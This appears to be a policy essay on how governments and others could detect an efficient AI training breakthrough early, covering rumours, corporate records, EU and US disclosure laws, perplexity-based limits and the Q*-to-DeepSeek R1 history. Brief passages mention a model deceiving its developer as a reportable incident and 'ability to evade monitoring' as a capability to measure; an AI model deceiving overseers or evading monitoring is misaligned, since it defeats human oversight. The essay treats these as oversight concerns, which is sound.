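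Some rumours turn out to be right. In November 2023 news reports described a secret OpenAI project called Q*, which could reportedly solve school-level mathematics problems. Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026) says that Q* later became o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, so the rumour gave about ten months' warning of one of the most important recent changes in AI. The reports named a company, a project and an ability, so a government had something definite to ask about. An office that collects rumours should write down what would confirm each one, and by when, before it looks for events that match.

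### Data on people and companies

Public records can reveal a new company before its founders announce it, but someone has to know which name to search for. Companies House, the British company register, shows that the investor Geordie Rose set up Ineffable in November 2025. Silver became a director in January 2026, after he had officially left DeepMind. An alert for his name would have found the company about two months after it was set up, but still about three months before the large funding round.

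In the United States, companies that sell shares privately usually have to file a short notice with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within 15 days of the first sale. The notice lists the people in charge and the amount sought, but doesn't describe the technology. Axios (2026) learned from an SEC filing that Core Automation wanted to raise up to $500 million.

Commercial databases can include funding that companies never announce. In *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), the technology outlet 智东西 lists two SSI rounds before the Nvidia deal, worth $3 billion in total. It also cites the database PitchBook, which put the total raised by then at $7 billion, more than twice the sum of those two rounds.

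Information about employees is less reliable, because people choose what to put on their profiles and when. Ineffable's six new "cofounders" updated their LinkedIn pages shortly before Kahn reported their appointments in September 2026. Four had worked with Silver at DeepMind, and three of those had helped him build AlphaStar, which beat top players at the video game *StarCraft II*. Such a cluster of specialists might form because of a discovery, or just because people often hire former colleagues. LinkedIn listed 33 people at SSI in July, though some employees may not have profiles and some profiles may be out of date.

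Job advertisements appear before staff profiles and can name a specialism, but a secretive company can make them vague or recruit privately. Visa records are slower to appear, as the US Department of Labor publishes its data on employers' applications to hire skilled foreign workers quarterly. The data include job titles and salaries but not workers' names. They also leave out citizens and permanent residents, so they would miss many teams entirely.

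Combining these records could give a fairly detailed picture of a person's career. If an office followed 5,000 researchers and 15% changed jobs each year, it would have 750 moves a year to explain, nearly all of them ordinary. Researchers who knew that officials were watching might avoid certain subjects or employers, and those on visas would face the most scrutiny because the government holds more records about them. A list of people thought to have valuable ideas would also be useful to foreign spies.

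An office could avoid much of this harm by following companies rather than individuals. It could use only public professional information to look for several specialists joining the same small company. It would examine individual careers only when there was other evidence of an advance. This approach would miss a researcher working alone, but most of the available data would not reveal one either.

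### When AI systems do the research

Hiring will become a weaker sign if AI agents take over research work. Core Automation wants small teams with agents to do what once took entire organisations. Sacra's *Core Automation's narrow timing risk* reports that the company's agents already help read papers, set up experiments, evaluate results and fix errors. If agents made each researcher five times as productive, the slowest version of Byrnes's final stage would need 3 people instead of 15, and their recruitment would be very hard to notice.

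Departures might become less informative too. A researcher who leaves a leading company loses access to its unreleased models, so someone with a promising idea has more reason to stay and develop it there. If the company's agents find the idea themselves, only a few employees might ever learn of it, and they might all stay.

Human researchers still matter for now. AGI House's *Jerry Tworek & Core Automation* reports that Tworek sees agents generating more ideas than people can, but it also quotes a warning that "There is no way to outsource your understanding." If choosing among those ideas remains difficult, tracking where the few people who are good at it move could stay informative even as ordinary hiring becomes uninformative. More automated research would also use more computation. Compute tracking might detect that increase, but it couldn't show what the agents had found.

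### First observers and lead time

The founders of a new company know about its research first, followed by close colleagues and any investors who see it. Investors may also follow researchers long before a company exists. Heather Gorham, then a partner at the venture capital firm Flying Fish, approached Silver in early 2024, nearly two years before he left DeepMind, hoping to back any company he started. Her firm was the first to invest. Governments and the public usually learn of a new company only from filings, staff profiles or the press.

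The lead time could be long, since SSI had existed for more than two years by August 2026 without releasing a model. But that interval is weak evidence of how quickly a working method would spread. Sacra expects that OpenAI and Anthropic have the money and customers to adopt continual learning quickly if it works. Most of the lead time therefore comes before the method has been demonstrated, when observers have the least evidence that it works.

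A government could use that time to ask to see the research, as Nvidia did. It would do best to ask when it notices an unusual combination of signs, such as several specialists leaving different employers for one small company soon after one of them publishes a striking result. Technical staff could then examine the evidence under a confidentiality agreement.

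## What developers must disclose

A government can ask to see a company's research, but the company can refuse unless a law requires disclosure. In December 2026, the European Union and California had disclosure laws in force for advanced AI, New York had one that would take effect in January, and the US government had a voluntary scheme. Most of the legal requirements apply only above a certain amount of compute or revenue, so a developer with little of either might not have to disclose a breakthrough.

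### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Trigger | What developers disclose, and to whom | How soon | Models used only inside a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market, with more duties for models that pose systemic risk | Documentation, notice of systemic-risk models and serious incidents, to the AI Office | Notice within two weeks; incidents within 2 to 15 days under the code | Mostly exempt |
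| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Public reports on new models; incidents and internal-risk summaries to the Office of Emergency Services | At release; incidents within 15 days; summaries every three months | Large developers only |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Same as California | Much the same, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Incidents within 72 hours; otherwise much the same | Large developers only |
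| US voluntary framework | Leading models, by criteria the government has not published | Access to the model, for the federal government | Up to 30 days before release | Apparently exempt |

The EU AI Act requires a company that sells a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The documentation must describe the training methods and main design choices as well as the compute, so it is one of the few documents in which a new method would have to appear. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

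If a model poses systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The notice is due within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of the company learning that it will. Companies can use the voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to send the AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model that explains, among other things, how its training method and data differ from those of the company's earlier models. An official who read that explanation closely could learn of a breakthrough directly.

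California's law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases such a model, which covers matters such as languages and intended uses but not training methods. Large developers must also include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

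Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This matters because companies may not release their most useful research systems. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers. Of these, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use, and the most common reason they gave was to keep an advantage over competitors. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the sample may not represent the field.

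California requires developers to report certain incidents, nearly all of which involve harm, such as a death after someone steals a model. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Neither a sudden gain in capability nor a much cheaper way to train counts as an incident. Developers can also redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, and a new training method would almost certainly qualify as a trade secret.

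New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's text copies most of California's definitions, but it shortens the deadline for reporting incidents and makes large private developers list anyone who owns 5% or more of the company. It exempts New York's universities when they do academic AI research, and some people expect a new method to come from that research. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act leaves out third-party audits and whistleblower protection.

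The federal framework comes from a June 2026 executive order that disclaims any licensing requirement. Lawfare argued in October that the framework works like licensing in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. These controls don't depend on a compute threshold, but officials can use them only against a model they already know about. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so a small developer can't tell whether the government would want to see its model.

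### A small company with 10^23 FLOP

Suppose a company with 15 staff and no revenue trains a language model that matches the best on the market, using only 10^23 FLOP. That is a hundredth of the European compute threshold and a thousandth of California's. At the 2024 rental prices that Heim and Koessler used, the run would cost about $70,000.

| Rule | The company sells the model in the EU and the US | The company uses it only internally | A large frontier developer trains and sells the same model |
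|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documentation on request, and probably the systemic-risk duties | Probably nothing | Same as for the small company |
| SB 53 | Nothing | Nothing | No report on this model, but protection for some staff who raise concerns |
| RAISE Act | Nothing | Nothing | No report on this model |
| US framework | Access if the company agrees | Apparently nothing | Access if the company agrees |

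Both state laws require reports only on models above 10^26 FLOP, even from large developers, which explains the last column. If OpenAI or Google made the same discovery, it could release the resulting small model without filing anything about it in either state.

California's legislators included a finding in the law that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be needed. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027, and every year after that. But it must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check. Both considerations favour basing the definitions on compute rather than on any measure of capability.

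### The Commission's power to designate a model

Of the four sets of rules, only Europe's would let a government impose legal duties on the small company because of what its model can do. The Act defines systemic risk by capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has them. Read literally, the Act would require the company to notify the Commission even though it had used far less compute. In practice, a company that knows it is well below the threshold may assume it has nothing to report.

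The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. It must consider criteria that include the model's size, data, compute, benchmark results, autonomy, ability to learn new tasks and number of users. Compute is only one of these, so a model trained with little compute can still be designated. The Commission can demand documents and, in some circumstances, test the model or obtain its source code. A company can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

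This power is well suited to a low-compute breakthrough that has already produced a product. Public test scores could prompt an alert, and the documentation could then show whether the cause was a new method, better data or distillation. False alarms would mostly just waste some time for the AI Office and the company. However, the power covers only general-purpose models on the European market. It would not cover a toy model that beats other tiny models but can't yet do much, however promising its method. In most cases, it also would not cover a powerful model that the company kept for its own research.

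The AI Office could also miss the breakthrough if the company released its model without telling anyone how much compute it had used, because the model would probably look like another good one from an unfamiliar company. The lead time would then depend on how quickly officials asked for the documentation.

### Triggers based on capability or spending

Other governments could copy the European approach and attach duties to test results. These duties would apply even if a more efficient method let a model reach the same capability with less compute. But capability tests come late, and their results depend on the settings a company chooses. The two harness changes that nearly tripled one model's score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, could move the same model from below a threshold to above it.

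A trigger that combined a score with compute would be better for finding breakthroughs. A law could require a one-page notice whenever a model matched the best score from a year earlier with less than a hundredth of the compute. The notice would state the training compute, the data sources and whether the developer had used a stronger model's outputs. If the compute needed to match a given score fell 16-fold a year, MIRI's median rate, a model at that threshold would be about six times as efficient as expected. If it fell 60-fold, MIRI's higher estimate, the model would be less than twice as efficient as expected, and many notices would describe ordinary distillation.

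If 50 developers a year each filed a notice and the yearly chance of a breakthrough was 2%, an office would read about 2,500 notices for every breakthrough. That would be manageable, because a specialist could dismiss most of them in an hour each. The requirement would be much harder to justify if each notice led to an audit or delayed the model's release.

Research spending could also trigger the duty to disclose. Unlike a compute threshold, it would cover a company that spends heavily on people and experiments without training a very large model. It would also cover well-funded companies without a product, such as Safe Superintelligence, which a revenue threshold would miss. Spending is easy to audit, and a company knows its budget in advance, so the duty could start long before a model exists.

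A spending trigger would not work well for the small company, though. If each of its 15 employees cost $500,000 a year, its payroll would be $7.5 million, and a trigger low enough to include it would also cover many ordinary start-ups. Spending triggers work better for large laboratories that keep their discoveries to themselves, while capability notices work better for small companies that release theirs.

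### Reports on how much research AI systems do

Some companies already disclose how much of their research AI systems do. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, without help, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

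These figures are useful because research by AI systems leaves little trace in hiring or publications. They also lag by only a few weeks. But the success rate depends on which tasks staff give the agents. It rises if staff assign easier work, even when the agents are no better, and it can stay flat while the agents improve if staff assign harder work. The rate also doesn't show whether any completed task produced an important idea.

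Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. The last measure would fill a gap in compute tracking by separating compute used for experiments from compute used to serve customers. A sharp rise in experiments on one new method might suggest that early results were good. But a low-compute method might use too few chips to show up in the totals.

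All these measures are weak evidence of a breakthrough. AI systems will probably do more research each year whether or not anyone makes a discovery, so a rising figure has a likelihood ratio close to 1. It is a better guide to how quickly discoveries might come than to whether one has happened. A more direct rule would require each company to report every quarter the largest compute-equivalent gain it had measured in its own experiments, and the sizes at which it had tested the method. Officials would then learn of a 50-fold gain months before it reached any product. Companies would object strongly, because the report would contain some of their most valuable secrets and a leak could spread the method to everyone.

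### Evaluators inside laboratories

Evaluators who work inside a company could see this evidence without the company having to send it anywhere. Dario Amodei included such evaluators in the principles for legislation he published in November 2026. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the idea as evaluators with "employee-like access". Anthropic plans to voluntarily bring in evaluators from several organisations. It says they will have access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, report incidents, and monitor measures like those it has proposed.

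METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early test of how much outsiders can learn and pass on. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had a high level of access to the company. It could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative so that it wouldn't help other developers. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

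Evaluators are looking for evidence of more efficient training methods, which would help competitors, so redactions will probably keep it from the public. A law could let evaluators share this evidence with a small number of cleared officials. Those officials would learn of a new method after the researchers and evaluators, but perhaps months before a release.

Even with access, the evidence can be hard to interpret. METR reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Evaluators are also expensive and specialists are scarce, so they could work at perhaps a dozen companies. They wouldn't be at the company with 15 staff unless something else had already drawn attention to it.

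### Employees and researchers who report concerns

Employees at any company can raise an alarm if they recognise what they have seen and feel safe reporting it. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. The danger can come from any general-purpose model the company develops, including one trained with little compute. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

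The protection applies only to staff who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who had just found a much better learning algorithm would probably not qualify, and neither would anyone at the small company, because it is not a frontier developer. Other laws might protect some of these people. The AI Act, for instance, extends the EU's general whistleblower protection to reports that someone has broken the Act. But a company can train a remarkable model without breaking any law, so an employee who reported one might not be protected.

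A broader rule could protect anyone who reports a major unexpected gain in capability or efficiency to a designated office, even if nobody has done anything wrong. The report would come from someone who had seen the results, and could arrive before the company trained a large model. Rumours about OpenAI's Q* project appeared in 2023, roughly ten months before the company released its first reasoning model. A confidential report could have included the test results that the rumours lacked.

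Companies could reasonably fear that employees would use such a rule to leak trade secrets or exaggerate a colleague's work. Requiring employees to report only to technically trained officials would reduce both problems. Anonymity would still be difficult in a company of 15, where everyone could guess who had made the report. Start-up staff may also own shares in the company, which gives them a reason to stay quiet.

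Proposed international agreements would go further by involving researchers directly. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and note that both have strong precedents. Inspectors could ask researchers what they were working on and compare the answers with the company's records. This could reveal a method that required little compute, whereas inspecting data centres probably could not. Scher and Thiergart also list algorithmic progress as one of the core difficulties in verifying an agreement. A later draft agreement from MIRI would limit large training runs and also restrict some research into better AI algorithms.

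A duty to answer questions is easier to defend than a ban on research because most of the people it affects could carry on with their work. But officials would need to know who the relevant researchers were, and keeping a list of them would create privacy and security risks. The duty would also apply only in countries that had signed. Researchers who disliked it might describe their work differently or stop writing things down, which would make other signs of a breakthrough harder to see.

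### Limits based on how well a model predicts text

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

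Before each token in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A tester takes the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next and averages the logarithms over n tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/n) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ]

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 50%, its log-perplexity is about 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options. A lower score is better. Log-perplexity is the pre-training loss in the scaling laws.

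Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI methods draw on the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict text, so this is the progress to track. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that these scores come from predicting code the models had not trained on. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, and thinks an "avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" is conceivable as soon as 2027.

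A better pre-training method lowers the loss without extra compute, so a limit on perplexity would detect an improvement that a compute threshold would miss. If the method gave a compute-equivalent gain of 1,000, the limit would treat a model trained with 10^23 FLOP like an ordinary one trained with 10^26. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR commentator who prefers perplexity to compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

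The score would be most useful for spotting a breakthrough if developers reported it with the compute used. A falling loss alone could come from a bigger model, better data or a better method. If two models had the same loss on the same test but one had used a hundredth of the compute, officials would know to ask why.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast a model's strength after pre-training. But he sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it, mainly because it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives some of his figures for OpenAI's models, with a separate index of their capabilities.

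| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss as one another, though their capability scores rose from 130 to 140. The arrival of reasoning models was the closest thing to an algorithmic breakthrough in recent years, and a record of pre-training loss would largely not have shown it.

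Kaplan also argues that developers could easily game a limit. They could change the training data or the format of the test so that a model scored a little worse without being less capable. Or they could comply with the limit and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks might be more dangerous. He proposes using several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

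Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 180. If one model splits the passage into 200 tokens and the other into 300, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.60. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead gives 0.18 for both. Companies would still need to use the same test and keep its text out of their training data.

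Gaming matters less if the score is only a signpost, because a developer has less reason to distort a number that leads to a phone call than one that could halt its work. Developers see the loss during training and can often predict it from smaller runs, so compulsory reporting could give officials weeks or months of lead time. Measuring the loss also takes little compute. Running 10 million tokens through a 10-billion-parameter model takes about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, or a few minutes on one H100.

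So even the small company could report its score, although an agreement between the leading companies wouldn't require it to. The measure works only for systems that assign probabilities to text. A brain-like learner of the kind Byrnes expects, or one that learns entirely from its own experience, might not produce a score, or might predict text badly but be very capable in other ways.

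## Who could see the signs in time

Company staff, investors, officials and newspaper readers see different signs of an advance at different times. Reasoning models are the best recent case for comparing what these groups could see, because journalists reported on the method before its release and a rival later published a working version. These models fell just short of a breakthrough, so the case mainly shows how information spreads.

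### From Q* to R1

| Date | Sign | Who could see it | What a careful observer could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI talk on step-by-step mathematics | Everyone | OpenAI is working on reasoning, as others are |
| November 2023 | Reports of a secret project, Q* | Staff see results, the public hears rumours | OpenAI may have a promising result and is worth asking |
| July 2024 | News of an internal document on "Strawberry" | Staff, then newspaper readers | The project is real and still active |
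| Summer 2024 | Private demonstration | US national security officials | A working system exists |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1 | Everyone, with evaluators slightly earlier | The method works and improves with more compute |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | Everyone | Other companies can reproduce the method |

In OpenAI's public talk *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision* (2023), Hunter Lightman, who later worked on o1, discussed the logical mistakes that models made in long solutions. This weakness was well known, so the talk gave no reason for alarm.

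On 16 November 2023, Sam Altman told a summit that he had recently been present for a major advance. OpenAI's board fired him the next day. Reuters then reported that staff had written to the board about a powerful discovery. It said some at OpenAI thought a project called Q* might be a breakthrough, and one source said Q* had solved school-level problems using vast computing resources. Reuters relied on anonymous sources, had not seen the letter and could not verify what Q* could do.

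A week later, The Messenger's *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023) cited two people familiar with the board's thinking who denied that the letter had arrived. But BGR reported that when Altman was asked about Q*, he called the story "an unfortunate leak", so an observer could reasonably have doubted the report of the letter and still believed that the project existed.

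The next strong evidence came in July 2024. Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024) described an internal document that its reporters had seen in May. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) identified Strawberry as the current version of Q* and noted that eight months of rumours had produced no reasoning product. Anyone who concluded that the rumours were empty was proved wrong within two months. An eight-month wait is weak evidence against an advance when companies need about that long to turn research into a product.

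In late August 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI had demonstrated Strawberry to national security officials that summer. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly preparing to launch new ‘Strawberry’ AI model* (2024) repeated a claim that the model scored over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) showed that the leak was accurate. The model, by then named o1, scored 94.8%, although the preview version that customers first received scored 85.5%.

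On a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, o1 scored 74%, against 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI also published two graphs showing that o1's accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. These graphs were better evidence than the exam score, which could be explained by practice on similar problems. The steady trend implied that scaling up further would improve accuracy again.

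Independent testers gave a less clear picture. ARC Prize found that o1 scored only modestly on its puzzles. The LessWrong post *OpenAI o1* quotes METR as saying it "could not confidently upper-bound" the models' capabilities in the time it had. METR therefore could not have told an official whether o1 was dangerous.

### The discovery and the cheap copy

OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Outsiders had to guess at the method from the announcement, as Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* did. Four months after o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and openly described how it was trained. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls R1's training the standard reference for reasoning models.

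1. DeepSeek fine-tuned its existing model, V3, on a few thousand long worked solutions. This taught it to write out its reasoning before answering.
2. It then applied reinforcement learning. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and training made the better ones more likely.

In the second stage, each answer's reward depends on how it compares with the rest of its group:

advantage of an answer = (its score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

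Suppose the model writes 16 answers and 4 are correct, with correct answers scored 1 and wrong ones 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. This training requires a way to check the answer, but no human example of how to solve the problem.

Reports of R1's cost vary widely because they cover different things. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the chip time for the reinforcement learning and related work. The dollar figures below assume $2 per chip-hour, which reproduces the company's published total of $294,000.

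| Item | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, an earlier version without the worked solutions (512 chips for 198 hours) | 101,376 | $203,000 |
| R1 (512 chips for about 80 hours) | 40,960 | $82,000 |
| Preparing training data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 147,336 | $295,000 |

This total leaves out V3. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost of V3 at about $6 million, while The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports estimates from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. The total also leaves out DeepSeek's trials on a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model, which gave the company the confidence to scale up. If V3's training data included text written by other companies' models, the total leaves out their compute too.

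The $294,000 is roughly what the method cost someone who already had a strong base model and knew what to do, and it excludes the cost of discovering the method. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Brown says o1 took years of research, much of which failed.

DeepSeek turned V3 into a reasoning model using 147,336 chip-hours on H800s, which can each perform about 10^15 operations a second. That is at most 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the European compute threshold. The low figure still mattered to governments, because compute tracking could have detected the training of V3 but could hardly have detected this step. Once DeepSeek had published its recipe, anyone with a comparable base model could attempt it.

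R1's release prompted investors to sell technology shares in January 2025, months before DeepSeek disclosed what the model cost to train. The company first gave a figure that September, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. The figure appeared alongside the peer-reviewed paper by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. One of the paper's reviewers, quoted in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, said the company "basically showed its hand".

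### An earlier advance that everyone saw at once

The winning error rate in ImageNet, an annual image-recognition contest, fell from about 28% in 2010 to 26% in 2011. In 2012, a network called AlexNet cut it to about 16%, roughly four years' progress at the earlier pace. Its designers, at the University of Toronto, trained it for less than a week on two gaming GPUs. The training used under 2 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a five-millionth of today's European threshold.

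The contest organisers saw the result first, but everyone else could see it within weeks. The designers didn't control the test, and the previous winners provided a baseline. Google bought the designers' small company the following March. Governments would have had years to respond, because the largest effects of deep learning came much later. With Q*, by contrast, the result, the test and the baseline were all inside one company.

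### What each observer can see and do

| Observer | What they can see | When they could have known about reasoning models | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff | Experiments and the model's reasoning | By November 2023 | Managers can stop the work, others can object or report it |
| Rival laboratories | Rumours, published results, their own experiments | Results in September 2024 | Copy the method, but not restrain the developer |
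| Outside evaluators | The model, for a short time | Shortly before release | Warn and publish |
| Government testing institutes | The model, if the developer agrees | Shortly before release at best | Advise ministers and regulators |
| Intelligence agencies | Briefings, informants, intercepted messages | Perhaps summer 2024 | Warn national leaders in secret |
| Private investors | Demonstrations during fundraising | Perhaps summer 2024 | Set conditions or refuse money |
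| Academics | Papers and open models | A full method in January 2025 | Repeat the experiment |
| The public | News and products | Rumours in November 2023, a product in September 2024 | Put pressure on politicians |

Only the company's managers had both early evidence and the authority to act on it, and they had commercial reasons to continue. OpenAI chose to show Strawberry to some officials that summer, between two weeks and about three months before release.

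A company can also show a model to customers before it shows officials. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that OpenAI demonstrated a new cybersecurity model to about 50 federal staff a week after it began giving vetted customers access. Government applicants for access went through the same vetting as companies. A briefing is useful, but an official who sees only a demonstration can't tell what the company left out. Officials could test the model at the briefing by bringing problems that the company has never seen.

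Better technology could let more outsiders test a model. Scher and Thiergart describe secure hardware that runs only code both sides have approved, so a government could evaluate a model without obtaining it. They warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Testing institutes could still use such hardware where they trust the developer not to tamper with it.

### What researchers said would change their minds

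Laboratory staff see the evidence first, so it matters what they would consider significant. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and published the results in March 2026. Twenty-two of the interviews covered what evidence would change the researchers' views about AI automating AI research, so the answers apply only partly to breakthroughs in general.

Coding ability came up most often, in eight interviews. Some researchers wanted to track the length of tasks that AI can complete, and one singled out tasks that take a person 40 hours. In five interviews, researchers mentioned "existence proofs", single demonstrations such as an AI system training a 7-billion-parameter model almost entirely by itself. Another researcher would be impressed if AI proposed a new post-training method and confirmed that it worked on a model with about 30 billion parameters.

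That last example is the most useful for spotting a breakthrough because it specifies both a new method and a test at a meaningful size. Some of the others were less useful as future signs. Success in mathematics competitions, for instance, also counted as an existence proof, but AI had already won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Two participants said that companies keeping their models internal would be a milestone. A forecasting researcher said that companies using very advanced systems mainly in-house would suggest very rapid progress. The paper reports that 17 of 25 participants expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal. By a narrower count, 10 of the 20 who gave clear answers expected this.

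Companies have many ordinary reasons to keep a model for internal use, though. Besides competitive advantage, participants in 10 interviews mentioned a shortage of compute, since chips that serve customers can't run experiments. But companies also need revenue, so if one with spare chips and an urgent need for money stopped selling its best model, that would be harder to explain without an unusual advance.

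Outsiders may not be able to see the most important evidence. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, a LessWrong post, describes AI's effect on the speed of AI research as the most important question, and expresses doubt that anyone outside the leading laboratories will know the answer. The signs it suggests the public can watch instead include the use of AI agents for longer tasks and new methods as important as reasoning models. Most of these signs would appear only after an algorithmic advance had reached products.

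### How signs combine

Two signs can be much stronger than one, but only if the second adds new information. In the earlier illustration, one sign raised the chance of a breakthrough from 2% to about 11%, or odds of 0.122. If an independent second sign has a likelihood ratio of 3, its effect multiplies:

0.122 × 3 = 0.367, which is a probability of about 27%

A third sign of the same strength would raise the chance to about 52%. "Independent" here means that once we know whether there is a breakthrough, seeing one sign doesn't make another more likely. A second sign that only repeats the information in the first has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the chance stays at 11%.

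Many cases fall in between. Suppose a newspaper would independently publish a story in 60% of cases with a breakthrough and 20% without, a ratio of 3. But half the time it repeats whatever a rival has published. Once the rival's story is out, the newspaper runs one in 80% of cases with a breakthrough (half of 100% plus half of 60%) and 60% without. The ratio falls to 1.33, so the newspaper's story raises the chance of a breakthrough only from 11% to 14%.

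Fortune's story on Q*, *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (Hetzner, 2023), repeated what Reuters had learned from its sources, so it added no evidence. In July 2024, Reuters described an internal document about the same project, which gave people who doubted the anonymous sources a better reason to believe that the work existed.

Two signs can also share a cause without one copying the other. In August 2024 Altman posted a picture of strawberries, and people involved in the project described its abilities to reporters. The Information noted that OpenAI was seeking new capital at the time. A company trying to attract investors might encourage both kinds of publicity whether its method was revolutionary or merely good. Better harnesses were also part of the reason several companies' ARC-AGI-3 scores rose, so an observer shouldn't have counted each score as a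 separate discovery.

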